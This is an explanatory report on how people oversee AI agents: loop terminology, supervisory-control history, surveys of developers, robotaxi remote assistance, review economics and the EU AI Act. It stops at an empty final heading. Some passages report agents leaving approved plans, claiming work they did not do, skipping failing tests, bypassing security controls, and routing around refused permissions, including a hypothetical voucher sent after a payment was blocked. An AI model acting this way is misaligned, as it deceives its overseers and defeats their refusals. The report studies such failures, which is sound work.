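# Human oversight roles in AI deployment and how they are expected to change

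## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of directing, checking, correcting and stopping an AI system, and answering for what it does. Organisations that deploy AI usually give some of this work to employees, who set the system's limits, approve certain actions, watch it run, review its output, take over the cases it cannot handle, and answer to customers or regulators when something goes wrong. People often call all of this "keeping a human in the loop", which is easy to confuse with the phrase's narrower meaning, that a person must act before the system can continue.

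Oversight became harder once AI systems began to take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. A chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy is not an agent, but the same language model becomes part of one when the shop connects it to the order database and payment system and lets it issue refunds.

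Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, locate this difference largely outside the model. They describe an agentic system as a model, a harness (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, login credentials and approval steps), an environment that its actions affect, and a person or institution that delegates authority to it. That authority can range from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions that somebody approves, to changing things directly. A shop can therefore adjust how much its refund agent may do by having an engineer edit a permission, leaving the model as it is.

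*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) repeats a distinction from the AI company Anthropic between automated workflows, in which a developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, and agents, in which the model picks each step as it goes. A person can review a workflow's steps once, before it runs, but an agent's steps do not exist until the agent produces them, so at least some of the checking has to happen during or after the run.

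### One refund agent, three arrangements

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads each claim, looks up the order, compares the claim with the shop's policy, and pays, refuses or asks for more information. One customer wants €80 back for a lamp that arrived broken.

With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take a given step until a person approves or completes it. The agent prepares the €80 payment, and the harness holds it until a clerk clicks "approve". The clerk sees a permission request, a prompt in which an agent asks a person to allow a particular action.

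With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The agent pays the €80 at once, and the clerk follows the payments on a dashboard and can pause the agent if any look odd. A shop might switch to this setup by turning on auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking permission each time.

With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts without anyone approving or watching its actions in real time. For example, an agent might send payments overnight, and an accountant might look at the totals at the end of the month. The accountant still provides some oversight, but only after the payments have gone out.

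Companies use the terms in roughly this way, though they mix the arrangements. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that at the consulting firm Cognizant, "in the loop" means a person must approve any transaction an agent initiates, based on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. Babak Hodjat, the firm's chief AI officer, told TechTarget that Cognizant moves processes to "on the loop" as its trust in the agents grows. The system then flags transactions that fall out of scope, and sometimes a second agent reviews the first agent's work and calls in a person.

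So the label applies to a single step, and one system can contain all three arrangements. The shop could let refunds under €20 go through unwatched, have a clerk monitor those up to €100, and require approval above that. If a manager then told customers that the shop "keeps a human in the loop", that would be true of only some refunds.

### Where the idea comes from

The "loop" in "human in the loop" is a control loop, a repeated process of measuring something, comparing it with a target and correcting it. A thermostat runs such a loop without a person, while a pilot who holds an aircraft's altitude by hand is part of one. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides research on such systems between 1940 and 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modeled the whole closed loop with the human operator inside it, and then turned to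 computers that help the operator make and carry out decisions.

The third phase produced the idea of supervisory control, whose best-known early treatment is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms underwater. Divers were reaching the limits of depth at serious risk to their lives. Remote manipulators were clumsy, and in murky water the operator could barely see what the arm was doing. Nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied jobs there alone. Supervisory control was a compromise in which a machine with sensors, motors and a computer makes its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls.

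A prototype from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) illustrates this. To unscrew a nut, the operator first guided the arm to the nut and recorded the position, then entered a short program: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met more than a certain force when pulling, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Once the nut came free, control returned to the operator. After that, a single button ran the whole routine, and the operator could halt it with a stop button or by pulling on the control stick.

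The operator here plans the job, gives the orders, monitors, and intervenes, and only intervening resembles the old job of steering the arm. The MIT researchers expected computers to take over some human functions in the long run and put greater demands on others. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the point more sharply in 1983, arguing that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard ones.

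Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-step scale of automation that engineers still cite. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, as with the refund clerk's "approve" button. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person. In today's terms, level 5 has a human in the loop, levels 6 and 7 come close to a human on the loop, and level 10 has the human out of the loop.

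A single ladder can't show that a system automates some parts of a task more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. The refund agent might read photographs and score fraud risk with no human involvement, propose a decision, and then wait for a person to click before it pays. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. Critics of the ladder have also objected to its basic assumption that every increase in automation reduces human control. The MIT arm counts against that assumption, since its operator had more automation than a plain remote manipulator offers and could still stop the arm.

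### The positions a person can hold

A person overseeing an agent can become involved at several points in a task, and what they know depends on when they do. The refund case has at least six such points.

| Position | In the refund shop | In view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Writes the refund policy and the spending limit | The rule and the reasons for it | The claims that will actually arrive |
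| Approves a plan | Reads the agent's proposal for clearing 300 old claims | The intended method and order | Surprises along the way |
| Confirms one action | Clicks "approve" on the €80 lamp | One claim and the agent's summary of it | Other claims by the same buyer, and whatever the summary omits |
| Watches | Follows payments on a dashboard | Pace, totals, sudden jumps | The grounds for any one payment |
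| Inspects the result | Checks a sample of closed cases | The outcome and the customer's reaction | Cases outside the sample |
| Investigates afterwards | Goes through the logs after a complaint | Many cases over many weeks | Anything the logs did not record |

A fraudster might open forty accounts and claim a refund for one broken lamp on each. The clerk who confirms individual refunds sees forty plausible claims, days apart, and reasonably approves them all. A colleague at the dashboard may notice an unusual number of broken lamps that month. Only the investigator with the logs can see that all forty photographs show the same lamp, and by then the shop has paid. Nobody has been careless, and adding a second clerk to confirm payments would make the shop look more careful but would probably catch nothing.

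People in the same position in the loop can also differ in how much they can do. Fern Halper, an industry analyst interviewed by TechTarget, distinguishes people who actively reason about the work from people who review outputs and click "approved". Both groups are formally in the loop. Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, told the same magazine that companies often say "human in the loop" without giving the person any authority. He thinks a specific person must be responsible for the decision and free to halt the process without a penalty, since otherwise nobody will stop it. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a takeover button in software does not prove that anyone has effective control. A clerk can hardly use the button well if the screen shows only the agent's own summary of why it is right.

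Zhu and Cai distinguish human roles that are missed when we picture only one human and one machine. The shop delegates the authority, the clerk exercises oversight on the shop's behalf, and the customer who is wrongly denied a refund is a third party. The customer may have the best information about the mistake and needs some way to complain, whatever the clerk's place in the process.

### Why the position is moving in late 2026

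Approval takes more time as agents do more work. If the refund agent handles 1,000 claims a day and a clerk spends two minutes on each, approval takes about 33 hours of labour daily, or four full-time clerks. Approval can also slow down a single task. A long software job can involve hundreds of small actions, and the agent sits idle whenever it is waiting for permission.

AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that duration. The agent's time horizon is the task duration at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. In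 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to the main figures relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

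An agent with a week-long time horizon can't necessarily be left alone for a week. Zhu and Cai point out that the test tasks are comparatively clean, many real uses demand far better than 50% reliability, and human completion time measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run unattended. At 50% reliability, someone still has to find out which results are wrong. Successive doublings of the horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

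The gains also tend to be larger on work that a computer can check. In one of METR's newer tests, models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. At the August ratio, nobody can follow everything the agents do as they do it. Yet more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The paper's November update put unaided success on tasks of that length at 35% in October, up from 13% in March. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training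 runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI's 35% looks low beside METR's working week, but the two organisations count differently, and requests from working researchers are probably vaguer than test tasks. OpenAI's figure seems more relevant for deciding where to put a person in the loop.

Programmers have begun to change their own role. In June 2026 a slogan spread among people who work with coding agents, urging them to stop prompting the agent at every step and instead design the loop that prompts it. Macedo defines this kind of loop as a reusable specification with a trigger, a goal, a check on the result, a stopping rule and a memory, which makes it similar to the MIT program for unscrewing nuts. Macedo classified fifty loops from a public library and found that 70% relied mainly on automatic checks, such as tests or fixed rules, while just one relied mainly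 on a human checkpoint. The library contains what enthusiasts chose to publish and doesn't show how closely they watch their agents in practice. Still, it suggests that these designers want people to write the check beforehand and be available when the loop gets stuck.

Most of these measurements concern software and AI research. METR's tasks and OpenAI's records do not cover refund desks, hospital wards or loan offices, where there may be no test that settles whether the work is right. Even so, a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by TechTarget, found that 74% of companies intended to deploy agents within two years and 21% had a mature model for governing them.

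What will happen to the people in these positions is partly a forecast, and the evidence comes in four kinds, each with its own biases. The shop manager's prediction that in two years clerks will handle only the exceptions is a stated expectation. A clerk's report that she reads every claim before approving it is a stated practice. The log of her approving claims four seconds apart is observed behaviour. The number of clerks the shop employs two years later and their pay are the realised outcome.

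## What do people who oversee AI systems do today?

Nearly everything researchers know about how people oversee AI systems today comes from what those people say they do, and the two most detailed studies are of software workers. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about their coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. A year later, for *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 people on the same topics, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions and monitoring.

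Neither study's sample was close to random. Dhanorkar and colleagues sought out heavy users at well-funded companies. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, which probably attracts people who already have opinions about permissions. The studies are good evidence of what kinds of oversight work exist, but much weaker evidence of how common each kind is.

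### Before the agent starts

A person can do much of the work of oversight before the agent acts. A developer writes standing instructions for the agent, lists commands it must never run, blocks access to certain folders, and decides which actions require permission. About half (50.5%) of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they set limits in advance.

People vary a lot in how carefully they set limits on AI agents. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues keeps adding to a list of things the agent may not delete. Another uses the default mode and has barely looked at the settings. A third had no say, because a different team at the company had set up the agent. In a large company, the people who set an agent's limits may not know the people who use it.

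Teams that build agents for other people often limit how much the agents can do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams during 2025. Its main figures come from the 86 respondents whose systems were already in use or on trial. Among the 60 of them who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work beforehand, so the agent only decides how to do each part. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's mistakes do no harm.

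Those step counts predate the 2026 jump in what agents can do, and today's agents probably run longer between check-ins. The teams said they deliberately gave up capability to get an agent they could rely on, and that reason for the limits may still apply.

Once the limits are in place, many developers plan the task together with the agent. They ask for a proposal, question it (one developer's example is "why do we need two classes?"), correct it, and sometimes write the central piece of code themselves for the agent to follow. They also split large jobs into pieces they can test separately. One developer learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a whole project. The agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one, which left the code inconsistent.

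The hard part of instructing an agent is knowing how much detail to give. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds exactly that route, with the stop fixed in the code. An experienced programmer would see that the length of the stop should be adjustable. People leave out requirements like this because they seem obvious, and they don't know in advance which ones the agent will miss.

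Dhanorkar and colleagues concede that planning looks a lot like ordinary good engineering, but they count it as oversight because developers described it as a way to prevent mistakes. Their four forms of oversight (control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards) also follow the order of their questions, which asked what people do before, during and after a run. Any estimate of how much of a job consists of oversight depends on the definition, and counting only review will give a smaller number.

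### While the agent works

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched their agents live. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did skimmed it. They noticed problems from crude signs, such as a run that took far too long. Redirecting a confused agent also worked badly, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start over. The researchers suspect that developers watched so little because they delegated small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. People who delegate a day's work face a different choice about how closely to watch, and the interviews provide little evidence about it.

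In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, respondents could select every approach they used to oversee an AI agent. Of these respondents, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when needed, 52.3% check the result once the agent has finished, 40.2% let it run with little monitoring, and 30.8% review its changes step by step. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people must switch between approaches. One interviewee is happy to leave the agent alone with unit tests (small checks on single pieces of code). Most respondents (70.1%) pay closer attention when the work is important or risky.

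The 69.2% figure for interrupting agents is compatible with the earlier finding that hardly anyone watches them. A person can stop an agent after checking only how long it has run, and ticking a box in a survey is easier than volunteering a habit in an interview. Time pressure also changes what people do. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, testing that it worked and shipping it.

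Permission requests interrupt the agent's work at points the tool determines, and the person has to decide on the spot. Respondents' accounts of how they handle these requests are somewhat inconsistent. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Another question of habit is how often people approve without much review, and 33.6% said they skim requests, while 20.6% said they approve by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One developer complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent.

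People do have firm limits, though. Asked what they would never allow, 61.7% named access to sensitive data, 58.9% email or other personal information, and 56.1% root access, which gives a program full control of the machine. Only 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, but 69.2% are less willing to allow it than other actions. Requests unrelated to the task put off 67.3%. In contrast, 98.1% are more comfortable with an agent that only reads files, and 82.2% are more willing to say yes when the agent runs in an isolated environment.

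People refuse an agent's request when the data is private, when the damage would be hard to undo, or when the request makes no sense for the job. One developer interviewed saw an agent request permission to delete the entire C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. When a deletion is justified, this developer prefers to do it by hand, with backups ready.

Refusals appear to be rare. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users approve 93% of requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A refusal may also achieve less than the person expects. The developer who saw the C-drive request once refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits.

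In the refund shop, a clerk might block an €80 payment, intending the customer to get nothing, and later find that the agent had sent an €80 voucher instead. The agent would have obeyed the refusal as the software recorded it, which covered only the payment. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools that let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

### After the agent finishes

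The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study talked most about reviewing what the agent produced. How strictly they review depends on what the code is for. One developer reads and approves every line that goes into an existing product, because colleagues will make decisions that depend on the developer understanding how it works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review is slow because people find code they didn't write harder to follow, and each time the agent fixes a problem, they feel they must reread everything in case it changed something else.

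Developers cope by taking shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four:

- They check the plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the agent's output and its summary of the changes.
- They trust the agent on subjects they don't know. One developer shipped a feature in the programming language Go, having not known Go a month before. Another gives two different agents the same prompt and feels more confident when they agree.

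The researchers regard these as sensible ways to cope with more reading than anyone could do. Whether they are safe depends on how agents go wrong, which users have often complained about. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. With a language model's help, they found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't want, leaving out cases where the agent wasn't able to do the job. These posts contained 6,623 complaints, which they sorted into 23 types.

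A developer who took the shortcuts, relying on the plan, the summary or the test results, would miss several of these types of failure. In 11.5% of complaints the agent departed from the expected course, often from a plan the user had approved. In 10.3% it reported doing something it had not done. One user, for example, found that one of 15 files reported as updated had not changed. Another 1.9% concerned agents that technically passed a check but defeated its purpose, such as one that was told to make failing tests pass and marked them as tests to skip.

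The percentages are shares of complaints, and people post about what annoys them, so the percentages don't measure how often a shortcut fails. Mittal and colleagues tried to get a better estimate by showing written scenarios to 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five types of failure. How often a type appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Thirteen of the 16 people who judged scenarios about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure unaided. Interview studies that rely on recall probably miss many everyday problems for the same reason.

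Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, and five of the 17 people who judged it said an agent had done this to them. This link may partly reflect imagination, since people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only read about it. But people whose agents had bypassed a control without their noticing would also say it had never happened.

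When something goes wrong, people often change the agent's instructions. Such changes made up 36% of the longer-term remedies participants described. Participants tightened permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, and checked more by hand after false reports. One participant threw away everything an agent had done, redid the fix personally, and still rated the failure as only slightly serious. Many users seem to treat cleaning up as a normal part of working with agents.

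Teams that run agents for others also rely on human judgment. Of the 31 teams that told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their agents, 74% use people to check the output and 52% use a second language model as a judge. These figures cover testing during development as well as live use, so they don't show how much of the agents' live output people read. All the interviewed teams that use a model as judge also use human review. Typically, experts review the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

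Programmers can check an AI system's work quickly, because software either compiles and passes its tests or it doesn't. Most other work lacks such a quick check. For example, one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed built an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, always in that order. Nurses work with the results, and the system passes uncertain cases to experts. If a mistake gets through, the team may learn of it only when the clinic loses money or the patient's approval is late.

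### Taking over what the system can't handle

Remote assistants for driverless vehicles have the best-documented oversight job outside software. When a car can't interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to an assistant in an office, who answers a question or suggests a way forward. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, and one hour of an assistant's time for every 34 rides.

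Waymo doesn't expect its assistants to watch cars continuously, since one person can't watch 43 cars. They wait for requests from the cars, which can reject their advice. The usual labels, "in the loop" and "on the loop", don't fit this job well. An assistant is in the loop when a car waits for their answer, but no assistant watches the car for the rest of the ride, so "on call" is more accurate than "on the loop". A separate team in the United States coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions.

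Companies differ in how much the assistant can do:

- Some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but the company told Congress that this had never happened outside training, as Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports.
- Tesla's operators can take control and drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.
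- May Mobility's staff suggest or approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it wants to go beyond its pre-approved behaviour, which is close to a permission request.
- Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, limits its staff to information and advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants step in, and all seven declined to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, it is unclear whether Waymo's ratio means that the cars seldom need help or that the assistants are very busy.

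Averages also hide surges in requests for help. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars asked for help at once that the requests overwhelmed the system and cars stood still at intersections, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. One power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help in the same minute, so a staffing level that suits an ordinary day will be too low when people are most needed.

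Assistants also make mistakes, and the car can reject their advice but doesn't always catch the errors. Federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car wrong information, according to the office of Senator Markey, a critic of the industry.

February's ratio of cars to assistants is already out of date. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing Semafor). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty at any time, though the real number will depend on how often the cars request help.

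The job of remotely assisting self-driving vehicles resembles a dispatcher's or control-room operator's. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. The company restricts phones and idle conversation at their desks, records each session, and has retrained some of its former vehicle operators for the role. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines.

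A person who helps an AI system with exceptions can end up handling nearly everything. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, recalls a supposedly autonomous system that Presto Automation sold for taking fast-food drive-through orders, most of which were overseen by remote workers in the Philippines. Similar figures are much harder to find for nurses, translators who correct machine text, or support staff who take over a chatbot's difficult customers.

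### Answering for the outcome

Somebody also has to take responsibility for the result. This role involves the least visible activity, but it can determine whether an organisation uses the system at all. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about how they decide where a language model belongs. The interviewees were comfortable when a model made suggestions and a person decided, because that person could defend the decision. They grew nervous when the model shared in the judgment and no one could say who was responsible for a mistake. For this reason, some teams delayed or dropped systems they thought were technically capable. Others went ahead after narrowing the model's task or adding a review step, so that a person was visibly in charge.

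An organisation can add a human review step so that a named person is responsible for a decision, but the reviewer won't necessarily catch more errors.

Many organisations haven't settled who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), 10 of 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK wanted clearer lines of responsibility, although AI was already part of their companies' core business. Three mentioned new AI councils or steering committees. Three, including one who had mentioned a council or committee, said that the provider or developer of the AI product is seen as accountable. If the refund shop bought its agent from a vendor, the clerk, the shop's manager and the vendor might each think one of the others is responsible for a wrongly refused claim.

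### The roles compared

One person often holds several of the roles below. A developer working alone with a coding agent may hold all of them, while a robotaxi company divides them among several teams.

| Role | When the person acts | What they see | What they can change | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets limits | Before any task | Settings, company rules, earlier failures | Forbidden commands and data, number of steps, which actions need approval | The developer, or a separate technical team |
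| Plans with the agent | Before one task | The agent's proposal | The goal, the method, the size of the task | The person who wants the work done |
| Watches | During the task | Action logs, reasoning, running time | Can pause, redirect or stop the agent | The same person, mostly in glances |
| Approves actions | When the agent asks | One request, such as a command or a file name | Allows or refuses that action | The agent's user |
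| Reviews results | After the task | Changes, test results, the agent's summary | Accepts, corrects or discards the work | Developers; experts such as nurses |
| Takes exceptions | When the system is stuck or unsure | One case, often at short notice | Gives an answer or advice; at some companies, drives the vehicle slowly | Remote assistants, specialist staff |
| Answers for the outcome | Before launch and after a failure | Reports, logs, complaints | Whether the system runs, and with what authority | Often unsettled: a manager, a committee or the vendor |

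## Why do organisations keep people in these roles?

Human reviewers cost money and slow agents down, but companies can have several reasons to keep them. The agent's mistakes may be expensive, the reviewer may know things the agent doesn't, or the company may want someone accountable for the result. The law may also require a human reviewer, or customers or staff may prefer one. Better AI weakens some of these reasons more than others. A company that reviews payments only to catch the agent's mistakes can stop once they become rare, but legally required reviews have to continue until the law changes.

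### Costly mistakes

The basic calculation compares what a review prevents with what it costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the review. A review saves p × d × L on average, so it is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, and an employee who costs the company $40 an hour needs six minutes to check a payment. Each check then costs $4. If 2% of payments are wrong, the employee catches 60% of the errors, and each error loses $500, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6. This is more than the check costs, so the company should check every payment.

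Then a better model arrives and the error rate falls to 0.5%. A review now saves $1.50 on average and still costs $4, so checking everything loses money. The company should have stopped doing so when the error rate fell below c ÷ (d × L), about 1.3%. But suppose the agent also makes some payments where an error would lose $50,000. Reviewing one of those saves $150 on average even at the lower error rate, and it remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below about one in 7,500.

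So as agents improve, human review should disappear first where mistakes do little damage, including where they are easy to undo, such as a payment the bank can recall. Practitioners already seem to think this way. Nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more comfortable with agents that only read files. Cognizant delegates more as its trust grows, which amounts to lowering its estimate of p. Dan Leiva, the adviser who complained to TechTarget about overseers without authority, would let agents handle rule-bound work on their own, such as routing packages.

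A company that stops reviewing everything still has good reason to check a sample, because it needs to know whether its error rate has stayed low. With 1,000 payments a day, full review costs $4,000 a day and checking 50 random payments costs $200. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer would find about one error a week. If the rate rose back to 2%, the reviewer would find about one every two days, and the company might need a week or two to be sure that the rate had changed.

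The formula leaves out the cost of blocking good payments. If reviewers wrongly stop 1% of them, and each wrong stop costs $50 in late fees and phone calls, every review costs roughly 50 cents more. The formula also treats each action separately, so it can't represent the forty refund claims for one broken lamp. And it treats d as constant, although reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A company that assumes its reviewers will always catch 60% of errors will overestimate what they add to a very good agent.

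### Knowledge the agent lacks

Sometimes a person catches an error only because they know something the agent was never told, such as that a supplier phoned yesterday to dispute a bill. Leiva gives the example of an unusual shipping return, which an agent can flag but a person should judge.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, divide work by whether success at it can be measured. In their account, human judgment matters when existing measures fail to capture what is going on. They count a check as ordinary execution, which a machine can do, once it has become a fixed test.

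Knowing things an AI agent doesn't may not protect a person's role for long. An employee who corrects the agent's payments leaves a record of every correction, which the company can use to write new rules or train a better model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse": experts who check AI systems produce the data later used to replace them. This probably happens faster when more of the knowledge the agent lacks stays the same from one case to the next. A rule about bank holidays, for example, needs writing down only once, but what a supplier says on the phone is different each time.

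### Liability

The calculation above assumes that the company bears the whole loss, but often it doesn't. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a claim and the customer loses $50,000. Few customers sue, so the company expects to pay only $250 on average. If the agent makes this error in 0.5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, each review saves the company an average of 75 cents. A review costs $4, so the company skips it, although it would save $150 on average if we count the customer's loss.

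Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will hire expert checkers where strict liability or demanding regulation penalises failure, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak, they expect companies to run agents without expert checks. They also point to a free-rider problem, in which each company checks less than would be best for everyone because its competitors can use the tools, precedents and safety knowledge that its checking produces.

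They expect AI vendors to eventually compete on how much of the risk they can insure, and to sell a guaranteed outcome instead of software. If so, some oversight jobs would probably move from the companies that use agents to the vendors that guarantee the agents' work, since a vendor that pays for every mistake has the strongest reason to look for them.

Liability can also lead a company to keep a review that catches almost nothing (d close to zero), if a signature makes the decision easier to defend, as Vishwarupe and colleagues' interviewees believed. Better AI gives the company no reason to drop such a review, because this benefit doesn't depend on the error rate. Mike Kazmier, head of AI at the software group Banyan, told TechTarget that the person using the AI remains responsible for what it produces. He sees no chance that companies will let agents run completely alone, and compares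 agents to brilliant five-year-olds who occasionally run in front of a car.

### Legal duty

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general rules on oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI in regulated products and AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

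Article 14 concerns the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people who oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
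- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The Article requires that a person be able to do these things, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each decision. A bank could probably let a system score loan applications while an employee watches, as long as the employee understands the scores and can overrule them. The oversight must also suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

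Article 14 requires a human in the loop for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A false match could do some of the most harm in policing, migration, border control and asylum, but EU or national law can waive the check in these areas if it considers two reviewers disproportionate.

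The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a second set of duties. Under Article 26, it must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page explains, which addresses Leiva's complaint. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell employees before using it at their workplace. It remains free to organise its own staff, and the Article doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee, so a company could give a well-trained overseer with full authority far too many cases to review.

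Article 26 also forbids police to rely solely on the output of a biometric identification system used on recorded material when they make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that buys a hiring tool in 2026 might never have to meet Article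 14 if the tool's design doesn't change significantly. But vendors update AI products often, so the exemption may be narrow in practice.

Other laws already require human decisions in particular cases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. In California, a law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed physician or another qualified clinician, rather than software alone, to decide when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Both rules apply however accurate the system is. A legal duty can therefore keep a person in the role long after the p × d × L calculation stops justifying it, although it can't guarantee that the person pays attention.

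### What customers and workers prefer

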